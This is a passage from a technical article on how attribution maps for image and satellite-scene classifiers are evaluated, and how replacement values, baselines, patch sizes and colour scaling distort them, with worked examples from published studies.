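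A cell can therefore gain credit just by appearing with an important one. Suppose a two-by-two grid has a dog in one cell, a cat in another and nothing relevant in the other two. The probability of *dog* is 1 if only the dog is visible, 0.5 if the cat is visible too, and 0 without the dog.

| Probability of being visible | Dog | Each neutral cell | Cat | Dog's share of the total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
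| 10% | 0.95 | 0.095 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| 90% | 0.55 | 0.495 | 0.45 | 0.28 |

At 90% visibility, neutral cells get almost as much credit as the dog's cell, because the dog is nearly always visible when they are. *Detailed saliency maps generation using model-agnostic methods* (Sakowicz, 2022) showed this with a real classifier on a picture of a dog and a cat, where the difference between the dog's cell and an irrelevant cell shrank as visibility rose to 90%. The cat's cell gained less credit, because the cat lowers the probability of *dog* whenever it is visible. Neutral background is therefore the most likely to get undeserved credit.

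Using more masks reduces the random differences between neutral cells, but it would not remove the effect in the table, where the values are already averages over infinitely many masks. Rao and colleagues also found that RISE gave similar results with 1,000 and 6,000 masks. Sakowicz, however, writes that the effect diminishes as the number of masks grows. Subtracting the average score over all masks would solve the problem in this example, since it gives the neutral cells exactly 0 and the cat a negative value.

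### Mosaics with negative attributions

*Focus! Rating XAI Methods and Finding Biases* (2021) used mosaics of four photographs, two of them from the target class, to rate six methods. Its score is the share of positive attribution that falls on the two target photographs, so random attribution would score about 0.5.

In *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024) also scored negative attributions, which should fall on the other two photographs. Suppose positive and negative attributions total +6 and −2 on the target photographs, and +2 and −1 on the others. The map does well on the original score, which they call precision, with 6/(6 + 2) = 0.75. But it does poorly on specificity, the share of attribution on the other photographs that is negative, with 1/(1 + 2) = 0.33.

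This happened in their experiments too. B-cos networks, which have a modified architecture and produce their own maps, had high precision but a specificity near 0, because their maps had hardly any negative values. Integrated Gradients mostly stayed close to 0.5. Fresz and colleagues also tested 10,000 existing mosaics of photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled dataset. They recommend LRP and SHAP for these mosaics, but even the best method's average specificity on ResNet50 was below 0.6.

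Precision also depended on the mosaic's content, and was much lower for two similar breeds of mountain dog than for cats and sports cars. The method may not be at fault, since a model that cannot tell the breeds apart may really use both as evidence. The ranking of methods by precision was also more consistent from image to image on the easy mosaics. On ResNet50, agreement was 0.88 for cats and cars and 0.71 for ImageNet, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. On VGG11, agreement was always below 0.6.

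A high score doesn't make a map useful, either. Fresz and colleagues point out that a map that marks a single pixel in the right photograph gets a perfect score. A map that highlights only the background can also get one if all the photographs of a class share the same background.

### Logic problems with known answers

Schwenke and Atzmueller used short sequences of symbols instead of photographs, with classes that follow from logical rules. An AND gate is true only if all its inputs are positive, and an OR gate is true if at least one is. Some datasets also included XOR gates, which are true if exactly one input is positive. Every sequence contained inputs that had no effect on the correct class, and these should have scored lower than any input the class depended on.

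They tested 14 methods on small convolutional networks and transformers, using 21 datasets. Their main results cover only models that classified every test case correctly. They were generous to each method, using whichever treatment of negative scores gave it the best results. The table shows how often information needed for the class scored below the highest-scoring irrelevant input, with both classes weighted equally.

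| Method | Cases with needed information missed |
| --- | --- |
| Integrated Gradients | 26% |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 28% |
| Deconvolution | 32% |
| DeepLIFT | 32% |
| KernelSHAP | 45% |
| Grad-CAM | 46% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 50% |
| LRP for transformers, classification-token version | 53% |

None of the 14 methods consistently captured all the needed information. Many did worse when the class depended on several inputs together, as in a positive AND, than when any one of several inputs was enough. Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ showed the opposite pattern. All methods did poorly on XOR, where no input is informative without the others.

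Part of the failure may lie in the models. A network can classify every example correctly while its exact output still varies slightly with the irrelevant inputs, and an attribution method explains that exact output. Schwenke and Atzmueller acknowledge this but still expect a good method to rank the needed inputs above the irrelevant ones.

They also argue that images mostly resemble combinations of AND and OR, because an object consists of several parts and can appear in many places. Exclusion is rare, since a dog in a photograph doesn't rule out a cat. This is plausible for landscapes too, where a harbour needs both ships and a quay (AND), but any of several wetlands may be enough (OR). If so, the XOR results matter less for satellite images. The percentages don't transfer to satellite images, because the inputs were short sequences of independent symbols, whereas neighbouring pixels usually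 resemble each other.

### Watermarks and brightness

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested whether attributions depend on what a model has learned or on what stands out in the image. They trained networks to distinguish 4,800 photographs of cats from 4,800 of dogs in three settings. In the confounded setting, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it helped predict the class. In the balanced setting, it appeared on half of each, and in the third, it never appeared.

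The models clearly learned different things. Clark and colleagues measured accuracy as the chance that a model ranks a random dog photograph above a random cat photograph. The confounded model's accuracy fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer predicted the class. The balanced model's accuracy was 0.89 in both cases.

The attribution maps hardly reflected this difference. In all three settings, pixels in the watermarked area got about twice the average attribution when the watermark was present and about the average when it was absent. For the confounded and balanced models, the table shows how much of the variation in this ratio each factor explains.

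| Method | Watermark present in the image | Watermark informative in training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deconvolution | 61% | 2% |
| Integrated Gradients | 70% | 2% |
| GradientSHAP | 68% | 2% |
| LRP, ε-rule | 70% | 3% |
| LRP, αβ-rule | 67% | 3% |
| Edge filter, no model | 39% | 0% |

Clark and colleagues conclude that the attributions depend far more on visual salience, such as brightness and sharp edges, than on what the model has learned. Attribution to the watermarks was even higher in the models trained without them than in the other two kinds of model.

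That last result may be correct. The accuracy of the models trained without watermarks fell from 0.90 to 0.85 on the confounded test images, so the watermark affected their outputs. An attribution method is supposed to measure effects on the output, whether or not the feature helps predict the class. The balanced model may also use the watermark, for example to correct for the brightness it adds.

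But these arguments don't explain why the confounded and balanced models got such similar maps. Only the confounded model treated the watermark as evidence for *dog*, and an auditor could not have told which model did this from the watermark's relative attribution. Clark and colleagues took absolute values, so their measure can't show whether the signs of the attributions would have helped.

They also repeated the experiment with inverted colour values, so that 0 stood for white instead of black. The pictures looked the same, but the watermark now lowered the attribution of its area under GradientSHAP and the ε-rule of LRP. The same happened under Integrated Gradients in the confounded and balanced settings. Under Deconvolution and the αβ-rule, the watermark still raised the attribution of its area.

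The formulas are a likely explanation. Integrated Gradients multiplies by the input's difference from the baseline, and the ε-rule multiplies by the input itself. If the baseline is zero, a bright watermark gets a large factor under the normal encoding and a small one under the inverted encoding. Deconvolution uses modified gradients without such a factor.

A second experiment on 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles fits this explanation. For every method except Deconvolution, brightening an image raised the relative attribution of its lightness channel, and darkening the image lowered that attribution. This happened whether or not brightness had predicted the class during training. Both experiments used one standard kind of convolutional network with the methods' default settings, so they don't show what would happen with a vision transformer or a better-chosen baseline.

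### From grids to continuous land cover

Failures on composed images carry over to landscape images more reliably than rankings of methods do, because many failures follow from the methods' formulas. Grad-CAM averages gradients over positions in every image. RISE assigns too much importance to a neutral area whenever that area is often visible together with an important one. In a satellite scene, the neutral area might be open water beside a wetland.

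Grad-CAM's failure on DiFull matters for models that respond to one part of the image more than another. For example, if a classifier has learned to rely on the centre of each tile, Grad-CAM could also highlight similar land at the edges. If a model averages over the whole tile, two wetlands in a scene can both affect the score, and highlighting both is correct.

Good scores on composed images are harder to generalize to real scenes. A photograph in the grid has a sharp border and fills 224 by 224 pixels, whereas a bog may turn into forest over a hundred metres. Suppose the border of a square patch is uncertain by 10 pixels on each side. The uncertain margin then covers 17% of a patch 224 pixels wide but 75% of one 40 pixels wide, so the smaller patch's score would depend mostly on where someone drew the border.

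The grids also separate things that belong together in a landscape. A lake's shore and the surrounding reeds may be valid evidence for a wetland, but a grid test counts attribution outside the target's cell as an error. DiFull also removes every interaction between cells, so it can show that a method assigns influence where none exists, but not whether the method divides real influence correctly between a wetland and the forest around it.

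Salience is a particular concern with satellite images because methods that multiply by the pixel value tend to favour bright surfaces such as snow, bare rock and sunlit roofs. Clark and colleagues call for benchmarks in which the informative features blend into their surroundings. For land cover, this could mean fading one real landscape into another and training a model on a known rule, such as "protected if at least a tenth of the tile is wetland".

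Researchers would have to repeat such a test on several datasets. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, found that a method's results on one image dataset do not necessarily hold on others. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) reports a similar result for three remote-sensing datasets. Among the attribution methods, Grad-CAM's maps changed least when noise was added to the images in two of the datasets, and occlusion's changed least in the third. A random map did better on this measure than every attribution method on two of the three datasets.

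## How the replacement value and patch size change the map

Software that removes a wetland from an image has to put something else in its place, because a network requires a value at every pixel. A model can respond to a grey square as it would to fog or tarmac, even though the square may look empty to a person. An occlusion result therefore combines the effect of removing the original content with the effect of adding the new content. It is also a single number for everything under the patch, which might include a wetland, a road and part of a field.

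### Five ways to remove part of a flood

Schlegel and Hänsch (2026), in *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, varied the replacement value and patch size on one model. The model was a U-Net, a convolutional network that classifies every pixel, trained to separate water from land in radar images. The dataset had about 450 hand-labelled images from eleven floods, each 512 by 512 pixels. Open water looks dark in these images because it reflects little of the radar signal back to the satellite.

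For each patch i, they replaced its content and measured the change in the predicted probability of water, y:

rᵢ = (1/Nᵢ) · Σ over all pixels of αᵢ · [ y(original image) − y(image with patch i replaced) ]

Here αᵢ is 1 for pixels outside the patch that the model originally classified as water, and 0 for all others. Nᵢ is the number of pixels where αᵢ is 1. If a replacement lowers the average water probability at these pixels from 0.90 to 0.87, the patch gets a relevance of 0.03. A negative relevance means that replacing the patch raised the average.

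Schlegel and Hänsch left out the patch's own pixels because the large changes there could bias the result. The map therefore shows how each patch affects the model's water predictions in the surrounding pixels. An isolated pond can get a relevance near zero even if the model recognised it from its own dark pixels.

Dividing by Nᵢ also makes the numbers hard to compare across scenes. Suppose a patch lowers the probability by 0.2 at 500 nearby water pixels and has no effect farther away. Its relevance is 0.05 in a scene with 2,000 water pixels, but 0.0005 in a scene with 200,000. This may partly explain why Schlegel and Hänsch found low scores in scenes that were mostly water and high scores in scenes with little water.

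### Larger patches, larger scores

The study used square patches 8, 32 and 128 pixels wide, with and without overlap, and superpixels of similar size, which are irregular regions that follow colours and edges in the image. Covering an image without overlap takes 16 of the largest squares, 256 of the medium ones or 4,096 of the smallest, and each patch requires another run of the model.

Scores rose with patch size, but squares and superpixels of similar size gave similar ranges of scores. A threshold chosen for one patch size therefore does not suit another. Dividing each score by the patch's area would solve this only if the effects of small patches added up to the effect of a large one. Interactions between patches, such as the one between two redundant wetlands, prevent that.

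Large patches covered narrow rivers together with the land on both banks, so it was unclear whether the river or the land had produced the score. Small patches gave more detailed maps, and superpixels followed the rivers and shorelines best.

*SAM* (Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020) tested how patch size and object size together affect the map by sliding patches of five sizes across a black 224-by-224-pixel image containing a tennis ball. When the ball was 84 pixels wide, patches of 5, 17 and 29 pixels produced blank maps, because the classifier could still recognize the ball from the uncovered part. When the ball was 19 pixels wide, the highlighted area grew with the patch and became larger than the ball, because a patch of width p touches an object of width d at d + p − 1 positions in each direction. With a 53-pixel patch, the highlighted area for a 19-pixel ball can therefore be up to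 71 pixels wide.

Later work confirmed that the choice of regions matters. *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality* (Pihlgren and Främling, 2024) reports tests of more than 300 combinations of settings on three convolutional networks. The researchers scored each map by covering pixels from highest-ranked to lowest, then in the reverse order, and comparing how much the class probability fell. On a square grid with one value per region, the formulas of LIME, SHAP, RISE and a method that averages the drop in probability scored between 14.5% and 15.9%. With superpixels and values blended smoothly between neighbouring regions, the same four scored between 17.6% and 18.8%.

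The choice of which regions to cover together had an even larger effect. With 400 altered images per photograph, the four formulas scored between 22.3% and 24.1% when the software covered each region with probability one half. They scored 9.0% to 17.3% when it covered as few or as many regions as possible, a method similar to KernelSHAP's default. Someone who compares LIME and SHAP with their default settings may therefore mostly be comparing two ways of choosing which regions to cover.

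### Random seeds

LIME chooses its masks at random, and Bansal and colleagues found that changing only the random seed often changed its map of a single photograph. They also ran a test that adds pixels to an empty image, starting with the highest-ranked. In that test, changing the number of superpixels made the average result vary 130.5 times as much as changing the seed did.

This ratio understates how much the seed matters for a single map, because Bansal and colleagues averaged each result over 1,735 photographs before comparing seeds. If the seed's effects on different photographs are independent, averaging shrinks them about 42-fold. Systematic effects, such as the effect of using too few superpixels, don't shrink this way. Users can reduce the seed's effect by using more masks, but this doesn't help them choose the number of superpixels.

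Sliding patches need no random seed, but their results weren't fully stable either. Changing the patch width by one pixel hardly altered the maps, but it did affect how well they located the object. For the ordinary classifiers, the standard deviation of the localization error was about 10% of its average.

### What the inserted content adds

To compare replacement values, Schlegel and Hänsch kept the patches at 32 by 32 pixels and filled them in five ways.

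| Replacement | Content of the patch | Typical map |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Channel minimum | Lowest value in each radar channel | Large, mostly positive scores, higher on land than on water |
| Class mean | Average value of land | Signs of water and land differ between scenes |
| Random constant | One value drawn from the distribution of nearby pixels | Like the class mean, with more local variation |
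| Patch substitution | Random patch from another image | Like the class mean, with a stronger contrast between water and land |
| Pixel shuffling | The same pixels in random order | High scores along shorelines and narrow rivers |

The channel minimum is a poor stand-in for missing data because very dark pixels look like water, so using it to cover a patch of land creates an artificial pond. Schlegel and Hänsch suggest that this pond contrasts so strongly with its surroundings that it disrupts the prediction, which makes the land it covers look important. In that case, the high scores on land mostly reflect the disruption caused by the pond rather than the importance of the land. A black square on an ordinary satellite photograph could cause the same problem, because deep water and shadows are dark there too.

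Random constants and substituted patches gave similar maps to the class mean because Schlegel and Hänsch averaged the maps over several random draws, and most of those draws were land, as is most of the dataset. Agreement between these three maps is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between three independent methods.

Pixel shuffling changes the arrangement of the pixels in a patch but keeps their values. In the middle of a lake this makes little difference, because the shuffled pixels still look like water. At a shoreline it mixes water with land and erases the boundary, and it can completely destroy a narrow river. High scores along shorelines therefore mean that the model depends on continuous boundaries, but it may also use the typical brightness of open water, which shuffling doesn't remove.

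### When water counts against water

With the class mean as the replacement value, water supported the prediction in some scenes and counted against it in others. Schlegel and Hänsch sorted the scenes into five groups. The last column describes the deletion test explained below.

| Group | Water coverage | Relevance of water | Relevance of land | Score as regions disappear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
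| I | Extremely high | Negative | Near zero or positive | Falls slowly, then faster |
| II | High | Positive | Negative | Falls to about 0.3 within the first 30% |
| III | Moderate | Negative | Near zero or negative | Falls slowly, then faster |
| IV | Low | Negative | Near zero or negative | Falls slowly, then faster |
| V | Extremely low | Positive | Near zero or negative | Falls equally low within the first 10%, rises at the end |

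They suggest that some large floods contain bright, rough patches that the model treats as evidence against water. Covering these patches would make the model more confident about the rest, as in group I. In group II, the replacement would remove clean, dark water that had helped the model detect water. This is plausible, but the study did not test it by changing only the roughness of the water.

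The contrast between the groups also comes partly from how the scenes were grouped. Schlegel and Hänsch described each scene by seven properties: the coverage of the predicted water, the size of its largest connected area, the irregularity of its outline, and the mean and standard deviation of relevance for water and for land. A program then arranged the scenes on a plane so that similar ones lay close together, and the researchers identified five groups in the result. Because water relevance was among the properties, scenes where it was positive would be separated from scenes where it was negative, whatever caused the difference. The researchers also grouped the scenes using the setting in which the maps differed most.

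The opposite signs appear in the maps of individual scenes, so the grouping did not create them. But the grouping cannot show that water coverage or the shape of the flood causes them. Groups I and II both have a lot of water, yet their signs are opposite. A fairer test would group new scenes by their image properties alone and then check whether the groups differ in the sign of the relevance.

### Deletion curves

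Schlegel and Hänsch then tested whether the model relied on the regions each map ranked highest. They deleted regions from most to least relevant and measured the Dice score, which compares the predicted water with the labelled water and equals 1 for a perfect match. If a map is faithful, the score should drop early.

They first deleted regions by adding random noise, but the model classified those regions as water, whatever had been there before. So they switched to replacing water with the average value of the land in the same image, and land with the average value of the water.

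Maps made with the channel minimum did poorly in the deletion test. The Dice score stayed close to 0.8 while the test deleted land and fell sharply only when the test reached the water, after about 60% of the deletions in group I, 70% in group II and 85% to 95% in groups III and IV. The area under the curve, which is large when the score falls late, was typically above 0.7. The class mean gave areas of 0.6 to 0.7 in groups I, III and IV, where land ranked above water. Pixel shuffling gave areas close to 0.7 in groups I and II but about 0.3 in the other three.

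Schlegel and Hänsch conclude that maps that rank water above land match the model's behaviour better, but the test favours such maps. Replacing water with the average value of land makes the model miss that water, and the Dice score formula appears to include the replaced pixels. A copy of the predicted water mask would therefore score well without explaining anything. The relevance formula excludes the effect of replacing a patch on the prediction inside that patch, so a map can measure relevance as intended and still fail the test.

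They recognise a related problem with pixel shuffling. Its maps rank small water bodies highly because shuffling destroys their edges, so a good deletion curve may be a coincidence. The evidence is also limited, because only 44 scenes, or about nine per group, remained for the deletion test after they excluded very cloudy images.

### Images unlike anything in the training data

A half-covered photograph rarely resembles anything the model saw in training, so a drop in the score may come from the missing content or from the unfamiliar look of the new image. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, measured this by covering random regions and recording the probability of the original class. The longer the probability stayed high, the more reliable they considered the replacement.

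The same replacement can be reliable for one model and not for another, so a person cannot judge it just by looking at it. When patches of an image were replaced with a constant average colour, a standard ResNet50 soon lost confidence. A ResNet50 trained with heavily altered images still recognised the object when much of it was covered, because it had learned to ignore blank patches.

Patches from other photographs did badly because their content didn't fit the rest of the image, even though each patch was realistic by itself. A diffusion model, which generates a plausible filling from the surroundings, gave the most reliable results. Simple replacements worked better with large regions, and generated ones with small regions. Overall, the replacement mattered most and the shape of the regions least. Pihlgren and Främling used one replacement colour throughout and so could not measure its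 effect, which means their results don't contradict this finding.

A high probability can also mean that the replacement removed too little. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that recognises a husky by the snow behind it. If a generator fills the deleted background with new snow, the evidence stays in the image and the probability stays high. Land cover is prone to the same problem, since the most plausible filling for a hole in a wetland is more wetland.

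Picard and colleagues found that none of the existing replacements they tested both removed the information and kept the image similar to the model's training images. Replacements that removed more information also made the image less like the training images. They propose generating a replacement image for each model that brings the activations in the model's second-to-last layer as close to zero as possible. This gave a better compromise, although the search is not guaranteed to find the best image.

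Vision transformers can also process an image with some patches left out entirely instead of filled. Blücher and colleagues found that a transformer responded to omitted patches much as it did to patches filled by the diffusion model. But omission still affects the computation, because the remaining patches then share the attention among themselves.

Picard and colleagues prove that even a linear model has no single correct ranking of pixels under deletion. Suppose two pixels have values of 0.1 and 0.9 and weights of 3 and 1. Setting them to zero changes the score by 0.3 and 0.9, so the second pixel matters more. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 changes the score by 1.5 and 0.5 on average, so the first matters more. Gradient times input gives the best order when pixels are set to zero, and the plain gradient does when noise is added.

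### Baselines for Integrated Gradients and SHAP

The baseline in Integrated Gradients and SHAP has the same role as the replacement value, although these methods don't slide a patch across the image. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) gives the example of a model that has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. If a patient's level is 0 and the baseline is also 0, Integrated Gradients gives blood sugar no importance, even though this level would be fatal. A black baseline likewise gives no importance to the black parts of a killer whale.

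Sturmfels and colleagues compared several alternatives:

- The most distant possible image avoids this blindness, but it contains a lot of information about the original.
- A blurred copy favours fine detail, because smooth areas hardly change when blurred.
- Random noise can match some pixels by chance, so users have to average over many noisy images.
- Real training images describe a missing pixel by the values it usually takes, but they also require averaging.

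On 1,000 photographs, Sturmfels and colleagues deleted the highest-ranked pixels and measured how fast the logit fell. Training images and uniform noise did best as baselines in most of these tests. The blurred baseline did equally well when the test itself deleted pixels by blurring them, so a baseline can gain an advantage just by resembling the values the test uses to replace pixels. They did not declare any baseline the best.

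More recent results on a ResNet18 show that the choice of baseline can also change which method scores best. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) tested Integrated Gradients and two variants on 500 photographs, scoring each method by its insertion test result minus its deletion test result.

| Method | Zero baseline | Mean colour | Blurred copy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
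| Integrated Gradients | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Guided Integrated Gradients | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Spectral Integrated Gradients | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.31 |

The spectral variant ranks first when the baseline is zero, and the guided variant ranks first when it is the mean colour. The score for Integrated Gradients nearly doubles when the baseline changes from zero to a blurred copy of the image.

### One year compared with four others

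Changing the baseline can also change what an attribution map explains. In *Carefully choose the baseline*, Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022) trained a small network on climate simulations. It took a map of one year's temperatures and predicted the global average temperature with natural fluctuations such as El Niño averaged out. For a simulated map of 2022 it predicted 15.4°C, and they explained this prediction using four baselines.

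| Baseline | Prediction for the baseline | Sum of attributions | Regions that stand out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero everywhere | About 0°C | 15.4°C | Most of the zone between 55°S and 55°N |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1°C | 1.3°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, two ocean regions |
| 2025 | 15.7°C | −0.3°C | North Pacific and Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18°C | −2.6°C | Most of the globe, above all the Himalayas and eastern Asia |

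With the zero baseline, the map mostly shows that the tropics are warm. With the 1850–1880 baseline, it shows which regions the network used to detect warming. Both maps are correct, but the Himalayas are important only in the second.

Integrated Gradients and Deep SHAP gave almost identical maps when they used the same baseline. Mamalakis and colleagues attribute this to the simple network and nearly linear task, so the agreement may not extend to large image models. Running one method with zeros and the other with the 1850–1880 average would have made a difference caused by the baseline look like a difference between the methods.

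Gradient times input uses an implicit baseline of zero, and what zero means depends on how the software prepares the data, as Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) explain in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*. If the software first subtracts the average from every input, zero means an average pixel instead of a black one. An average pixel then gets an attribution of 0, and a dark lake can get a large one.

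An average may itself be unrealistic. The average of many satellite images is a brownish blur unlike any recorded image. Higgs and colleagues add that a straight path between two realistic states can pass through impossible ones. For weather models, they suggest baselines with a clear meaning, such as another forecast or the usual conditions for that day of the year.

### Whether one baseline suits all scenes

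Mamalakis and colleagues argue that a single baseline should be enough for classification if it favours no class. Such a baseline is hard to find. When Picard and colleagues showed their models images containing only a replacement, the models confidently predicted some class for most of them. Picard and colleagues propose a baseline that differs between models but is the same for every image.

A fixed baseline makes attributions easier to compare across scenes. Suppose a linear model gives brightness a weight of 1, and a patch of snow has a brightness of 0.9. If the baseline is each scene's average brightness, the snow gets an attribution of 0.05 in a snowy scene with an average of 0.85, but 0.70 in a dark forest with an average of 0.20. The model has no interactions, so the baseline alone causes this difference. With a fixed baseline of 0.5, the snow gets 0.40 in both scenes. Baselines made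 by blurring the image or filling the patch from its surroundings can cause the same problem, because they also change with the scene.

A fixed baseline can suit some scenes badly. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) looked for tumours in microscope slides and found problems with every standard baseline. Zeros can have an unintended meaning for the model, the dataset average favours the most common class, and random patches may come from the same class as the slide. It therefore compares tumour slides with patches from healthy ones, which works well for finding what makes a slide look cancerous. But if healthy slides were given a tumour baseline, the two kinds of map would measure different things and could not be compared on one scale.

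An office that maps protected land is safer using one baseline for all scenes and checking the results against a second map made with a very different baseline. If a forest supports protection when the software replaces it with average land but counts against protection when the software replaces it with bare soil, each attribution describes the forest relative to the replacement used, and a third replacement could change the sign again.

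## How colour scaling and tiling distort comparisons

Two displayed maps may not be comparable even when they use the same model, method and baseline. Software usually colours each image's attributions on a different scale, and it cuts large scenes into tiles before the model processes them. Scaling changes only the displayed colours, so anyone who has kept the raw attributions can undo it, but tiling changes the attributions themselves.

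### From raw numbers to colours

Captum is Meta's attribution library for the PyTorch framework, and Stomberg and colleagues used it for their landscape maps. With its default settings, its plotting function processes a map in five steps:

1. It adds up the attributions of a pixel's channels, so that each pixel has one number.
2. It takes the absolute value.
3. It calculates an upper limit. To do this, it sorts the values from smallest to largest, adds them up in that order, and takes the value at which the running total reaches 98% of the whole.
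4. It divides every value by this limit and sets anything above 1 to 1.
5. It colours the result in shades of blue, without a colour bar.

The first two steps can hide a pixel's importance. If a pixel's attribution is +0.5 in the near-infrared band and −0.5 in the red band, the sum is 0 and the pixel looks irrelevant, although the model may depend on the contrast between the bands. An example in *Visualizing Results*, a guide to Zennit, another attribution library, takes absolute values before adding, which would give the same pixel a value of 1.

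The third step limits the effect of outliers, but a small change in one pixel can alter the whole map. Suppose 1,000 pixels have an attribution of 0.1 each, and one more pixel has 2. The outlier accounts for less than 2% of the total, so the limit is 0.1 and all 1,001 pixels appear in full colour. If the outlier is 3 instead, it accounts for more than 2% of the total and becomes the limit. The other 1,000 pixels then have a scaled value of about 0.03 and almost disappear, although their attributions have not changed.

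Captum calculates separate colour limits when a user displays positive and negative attributions in two pictures. If the strongest positive value in a scene is 0.80 and the strongest negative value is −0.02, both pictures reach full colour, so the evidence against the class looks as strong as the evidence for it.

Other tools scale and colour maps differently by default. Zennit stretches each map from its own minimum to its own maximum and colours the result from blue through white to red. For a map that runs from −0.5 to 1, white falls at 0.25, so a pixel with no attribution looks pale blue, like weak evidence against the class. Zennit's "symmetric" option puts white at zero. A copy of a common Grad-CAM library on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and code, also subtracts each map's minimum and divides by its maximum. An older version of MONAI, a medical imaging library, reversed the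 map as well, so the smallest value became 1 and the largest 0. According to Google Cloud's *Configure feature-based visualization settings*, the service's default display depends on the attribution method, so someone who compares two methods with the default settings may also be comparing two display styles.

### One threshold on two tiles

If the highest raw attribution is 0.80 in tile A and 0.02 in tile B, software that divides each map by its own maximum makes both maps peak at 1.

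| Tile | Raw attribution | Scaled separately | Common scale from 0 to 0.80 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| B | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| B | 0.015 | 0.75 | 0.02 |

A threshold of 0.5 on the separately scaled maps selects raw values above 0.40 in tile A and above 0.01 in tile B. It keeps a pixel with a value of 0.015 in tile B but rejects one in tile A with a value of 0.39, 26 times as large. If tile B contains nothing that the model responds to, the pixels selected there may be noise.

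In 2020, Captum did not scale an attribution map if its upper limit was below 0.00001, to avoid magnifying rounding errors. A user objected (andreimargeloiu, in *Why not scale values when attribution values smaller than 1e-5?*) because some networks have tiny gradients everywhere. The user was studying networks trained to withstand deliberately misleading images, and the SmoothGrad maps for these networks came out essentially white. Captum's warning did not appear in the user's notebook, and finding the cause took hours. The developers agreed to change this, and Captum now scales such maps and shows a warning.

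Small attribution values are not necessarily noise, and Stomberg and colleagues label the colour bar of their Grad-CAM attributions in millionths. But someone who sees the map without its colour bar can't tell a strong response from a magnified rounding error.

Thresholds are also used in later analysis. In *What's in an Earth Embedding?*, Betti, Ricke and colleagues (2026) studied SatCLIP, a model that learns to match satellite images with their coordinates. They computed maps for 50 images around each of four cities, applied a threshold to turn each map into a mask, cut out the highlighted regions and grouped similar ones. They found roundabouts typical of the European cities, and suburban housing clusters and large industrial or storage sites typical of the American ones.

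The result shows what kinds of object the maps highlight, as intended. The scale used to create the masks determines whether it could also show that the model relies *more* on roundabouts in Paris than in New York. If each map is scaled separately, every image contributes some regions, even images to which the model barely responded.

### What a common scale repairs

A common absolute scale gives the same raw value the same colour in every tile. In the example above, a raw threshold of 0.40 would select part of tile A and nothing in tile B.

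In Zennit, users can set the lower and upper limits of the colour scale and use the same two numbers for every map. Captum's plotting function has no such setting, and its colour bar doesn't help because it shows the scaled values and would run from 0 to 1 for both tiles. One workaround is to join all the raw maps into a single array before plotting, so that Captum calculates one limit for the whole scene. The SHAP library's plotting function, in a copy published by Snyk, takes its limit from all the images in one call, but two separate calls can still produce different scales.

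If the colour scale's limit were the overall maximum, a single extreme pixel among 64 tiles would make everything else pale. Stomberg and colleagues instead set the colour range for each attribution method at the 99.9th percentile of all absolute values, after averaging them across similar features. For 64 tiles of 256 by 256 pixels, this would leave about 4,200 of the 4.2 million pixels beyond the end of the scale. An office comparing two years should calculate the limit once and use it for both, because otherwise a few new extreme values in the second year would make unchanged forest look less important.

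A common scale reduces contrast in tiles with a narrow range of values. InterpretML, a library for tabular data, originally scaled each heatmap separately and later switched to one range for all plots. A user then asked for more contrast (bverhoeff, in *Improve contrast of interaction heatmaps*). The problem is worse for saved images. With 256 shades, tile B's values from 0 to 0.02 would occupy only about seven, so most of its detail would be permanently lost. It is better to store the raw numbers and make a second, clearly labelled picture for the faint tiles.

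A common colour scale doesn't remove differences that were already in the raw values. A wetland still gets less attribution where other wetlands make it redundant or where the score is already close to its maximum, and a baseline can still suit one scene better than another. The scale is also meaningful only within one setup. Raw values from another layer, target score or patch size are in different units, so plotting them with the same colours would suggest an invalid comparison.

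### The same maps under four scalings

The best evidence that scaling changes results comes from weakly supervised localisation, in which researchers train a classifier on whole-image labels and then use its attribution maps to locate the object. They usually scale each map, apply the same threshold to all of them, and draw a box around the region above it.

Kim, Choe and colleagues (2021), in *Normalization Matters in Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, applied four scalings to class activation maps from three convolutional networks:

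- Min–max subtracts the map's minimum and then divides by the new maximum.
- Max divides by the maximum and leaves negative values negative.
- PaS subtracts the minimum and divides by the 90th percentile, so that a few very high values don't make the rest look small.
- IVR, their own proposal, subtracts a percentile instead of the minimum and then divides by the new maximum.

Under min–max scaling, one unusually low value can change which parts of an image pass a fixed threshold. Suppose the background of a photograph has a value of 0, the object has 0.3, and the map runs from −0.1 to 0.4. Min–max scaling puts the background at 0.2 and the object at 0.8, so a threshold of 0.5 separates them. Suppose a second photograph is the same except that one position has a value of −0.6. The background rises to 0.6 and the object to 0.9, so the same threshold selects almost the whole image. Max scaling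 puts the background at 0 and the object at 0.75 in both photographs.

Kim and colleagues saw this in real maps. In one experiment on bird photographs, min–max scaling failed to locate the bird in almost all images whose map had a minimum below −0.07. The table shows results on these photographs for ordinary training and three variants that encourage a network to use more of the object. HaS hides random patches during training, CutMix pastes patches from one photograph into another, and ADL suppresses the most active regions. Each score is the percentage of images in which the predicted box overlapped the true box enough, averaged over a lenient, a medium and a strict requirement.

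| Training | Min–max | Max | PaS | IVR |
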